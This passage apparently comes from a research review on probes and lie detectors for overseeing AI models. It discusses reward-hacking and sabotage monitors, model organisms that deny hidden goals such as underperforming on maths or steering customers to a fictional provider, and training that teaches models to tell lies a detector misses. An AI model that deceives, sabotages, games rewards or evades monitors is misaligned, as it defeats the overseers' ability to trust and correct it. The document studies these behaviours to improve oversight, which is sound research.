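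Some evidence suggests that removing a direction can leave the information it encodes in the model. When Jayabahu removed a direction in the secret-bit game, probes could still read the bit, so the test couldn't show whether the model needed that information. Even when a removal leaves no linear trace of the label in one set of activations, the label may still be encoded at other tokens, in other layers or nonlinearly.

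Jain and colleagues' evidence from attention heads is less convincing. For the character who wants harmony, switching off six important heads together had only 18% of the sum of their separate effects. They conclude that the heads compensate for one another. But if the heads were spare copies, we would expect the combined effect to be larger than the sum, because the remaining heads would make up for any single head that was switched off.

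To answer the objection, researchers would have to remove every copy they could find. For the scholar of 1500, they could remove truth directions at every token and layer, train new probes, including nonlinear ones, and repeat this until no probe could separate true statements from false ones. They would also have to check that the model still wrote normally, and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions. If the persona still made the model accept the old falsehoods, spare copies would be an unlikely explanation for Ghosh's result. If it no longer did, they could restore the original direction by itself. If the model then accepted the falsehoods again, it could use that direction after all, and the other copies would have hidden this when Ghosh removed it.

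## Why does the difference matter for overseeing AI systems?

A developer can use a probe to choose which outputs people should review, to certify that a model is honest, or to change the model by steering or training it. These uses need different evidence. For review, it may be enough for the probe's score to track something that usually accompanies lying, as long as the two keep occurring together. To certify honesty, the developer needs evidence that the score tracks what the model believes. Steering requires a direction that affects what the model does, and training requires a score that keeps tracking lying as the model learns to lower it.

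### Choosing outputs to review

Cooney and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call the more modest aim the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can still help an audit when used alongside other tools.

Such a detector can fail when conditions change. Suppose a developer collects lies for validation by instructing a model to deceive, and words about deception appear in 95% of the conversations with lies and 1% of the honest ones. The probe flags only those words. After release, the model lies without being instructed to, and the words accompany only 10% of its lies, so the probe misses the other 90%.

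| | Validation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 100 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1% | 1% |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.97 | 0.545 |

The validation score is still 0.97, and the developer can't calculate the last column because nobody has labelled the answers in deployment. The number of alarms hardly changes either. If the 1,000 lies are among a million answers, 9,990 false alarms bring the total to 10,090, instead of the expected 10,940. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers would be a better check, provided the reviewers can recognise a lie. A sample of 5,000 would contain four or five lies on average, compared with the 0.25 the developer expected.

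Real probes have shown similar weaknesses. EleutherAI tested five linear probes in a lie-detection contest, and each gave significantly inverted scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Apollo Research found that its deception probe scored honest answers about deception-related subjects much higher than ordinary answers, and acknowledged that the probe may partly detect text about deception. Wang and colleagues' harmfulness probes also seemed to depend on how prompts were phrased.

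### Monitors for cheating and sabotage

Recent monitors have nevertheless done well. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies AI agents that earn rewards through shortcuts, such as stealing an answer key. Goodfire reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. It seems to define the behaviour broadly, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution against instructions.

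The researchers used difference in means on simple artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Their probes caught cases that language models reading the agents' written reasoning missed, and also worked on data unlike their training examples.

Goodfire checked whether the direction stood for a concept by finding the internet text that scored highest along it. One passage described processors designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the training examples, so the direction probably isn't responding to a pattern specific to them. But the writers of both passages were only describing cheating, so the direction may respond to cheating as a topic.

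The difference may not matter much for review, because an agent that cheats probably also processes information about cheating. A false alarm does little harm if someone pauses the training run to check it. But the claim that models "know" they are cheating needs stronger evidence.

In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI tested probes as monitors for sabotage. They trained the probes on up to 152,980 conversations from 28 groups of data. In the false examples, the model contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a calculation. They included equal numbers of true and false examples and controlled for length so that it wouldn't reveal the label.

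They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to do something else. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Comparing the two scores cancels out any confounder from earlier in the conversation that raises both equally.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger when false alarms had to be rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for the agent Qwen3.5-397B flagged a larger share of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

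The secret instruction is a confounder that can't fully explain these results. Steps before the agent began its secret task counted as negative examples, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those too. The probes may still perform somewhat worse in practice. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, and on BashArena they asked specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. A developer would have to set the threshold in advance and might not know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

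Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their training conversations are artificial. *SynthDeception* (2026), also from FAR.AI, introduces a synthetic dataset of realistic agent tasks in several fields. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and test how the earlier ones perform as models get larger.

### Certifying that a model is honest

A certificate of honesty relies on the probe raising no alarm. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. The probe raises a false alarm on 1% of honest denials, and the auditor updates on its result:

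| Chance that the denial is a lie | If the probe catches 95% of lies | If the probe catches 10% of lies |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | 91% | 53% |
| After no alarm | 0.6% | 9.2% |

An alarm from either probe is worth investigating, but an auditor can conclude almost nothing when the weaker probe raises no alarm. If the validation data differ from the audit data, the auditor may also mistake the weaker probe for the stronger one.

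Cooney and colleagues contrast the weak hope with a "strong hope" that detectors could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They prompted 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie, and tested four detectors on them. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

They then used model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Each of their 13 organisms had a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked, such as inventing citations on AI safety or underperforming on maths questions in English. A model trained to make a false statement isn't necessarily lying, because it might have come to believe the statement or learned to produce it automatically. The researchers therefore kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning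 showed the hidden belief.

They also tested some organisms on tasks that depended indirectly on the belief. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is a woman translated "I went to the bakery" into French with a feminine verb form. The organisms with beliefs about gender used those beliefs in 60% of such tasks in one version and 78% in another. On 94% of new questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

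The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
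| Probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes kept an AUROC of 0.75, but at the thresholds the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, the first was barely better than guessing.

A judge model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the test favoured this method, because the researchers had removed the lies that didn't show in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that testing lie detectors is circular more generally, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some way.

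Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on seven of these organisms and one of their own. Their probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the probe separated the denials almost perfectly, which differences in wording can't explain. But finetuning on a topic might change how a model processes any question about it, and a probe could respond to that change instead of to the lie.

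Across the eight organisms, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. The researchers got 0.913 without a probe, by asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the written reasoning had flagged, and because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold chosen in advance.

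The AUROC on the maths organism was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model didn't necessarily believe it had the hidden goal when they asked. After they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That supports their explanation, but it also means that a low score could occur because the probe missed a lie or because there was no lie to find, and we can't tell which by using another probe of the same kind.

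Even a perfect detector of beliefs could mislead an auditor who tested a model in the wrong setting. The researchers trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so an auditor who tested only the free version would have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal.

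### Steering and training with a direction

Good detection doesn't show that a direction controls the model's answers, as Ghosh's scholar from 1500 illustrates. A developer who wants to steer a model towards honesty needs to test how steering changes its answers, compare that change with the effect of random directions, and check for side effects.

Training is riskier because it can change the model so that the score no longer indicates lying. In the invented example, a model could get perfect scores by avoiding words about deception while lying as often as before. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label training data. The resulting model could become more honest, or it could learn to tell lies that the detector missed.

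The share of lies the detector catches makes a large difference. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the study, suggests that when a detector catches nearly all lies, the model has too few uncaught ones to learn from. A probe that tracks a confounder misses a whole class of lies, so this use depends heavily on what the direction encodes.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to larger models. The detector sent suspicious answers to a trusted reviewer during labelling. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one.

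The method produced many more false alarms when the detector's training data came from a different source. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on matching data flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on two other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. The errors were false alarms because the researchers had fixed the share of lies caught. If they had fixed the threshold instead, as in the invented example, the change of data could have caused missed lies.

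### Explaining activations in words

A probe can detect only the distinction it was trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't require choosing a distinction in advance. One copy of a model turns an activation h into a short text, and another copy reconstructs it as ĥ from that text alone. The two copies are trained together to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

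Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require every statement in the text to be true. The explanations often contained false details, such as a king the original passage never mentioned, though their general themes were more reliable.

Editing an explanation can test whether it describes something the model uses. In one experiment, a user asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions into activations and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name the number to choose, so this is fairly good evidence that the explanation captured how the model represented the reward, but the model's behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

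Like probes, the method is hard to check when the subject is belief, because researchers can't observe a belief directly. Some explanations suggested that a model suspected it was being tested, even when its written reasoning didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried changes that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use, and tended to become less common when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look realistic. The signs also became more common when the researchers steered the model towards a representation of being tested, and less common when they steered it away.

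These results could mean that the model believes it is being tested, or only that its activations reflect the prompt's resemblance to test material. Making a prompt more realistic removes both reasons to suspect a test and wording typical of tests. The researchers also warn that the copy of the model that writes the explanations might infer things the activation doesn't encode. They don't treat the frequency of such explanations as the probability that a model believes it is in a test.

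### What to disclose with a probe result

A developer who reports a probe result should say what the probe is for and how it was made, including the training examples, the labelling rule, the layer and tokens, and any question inserted before the score was read. The report should also give the exact instructions, because their wording strongly affected how well Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes performed. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the words, and with simply asking the model, would show what the activations add.

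Besides the AUROC, the developer should report the share of lies caught, the share of honest answers flagged, and which data were used to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the code that set the threshold for an earlier deception probe. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

A report that makes a claim about honesty should explain how the researchers established what the model believed, and list the personas and settings they tested. It should also state whether the model's training used this probe or a similar detector. A report that makes a claim about steering should compare the direction's effect with that of random directions, and describe what happens when the direction is removed.

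The developer should also test the probe where truth conflicts with likely confounders, as in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, and report those results separately. In the invented example, the probe caught 950 of the 1,000 validation lies. Separate figures would have shown that it caught all 950 lies accompanied by words about deception and none of the other 50.
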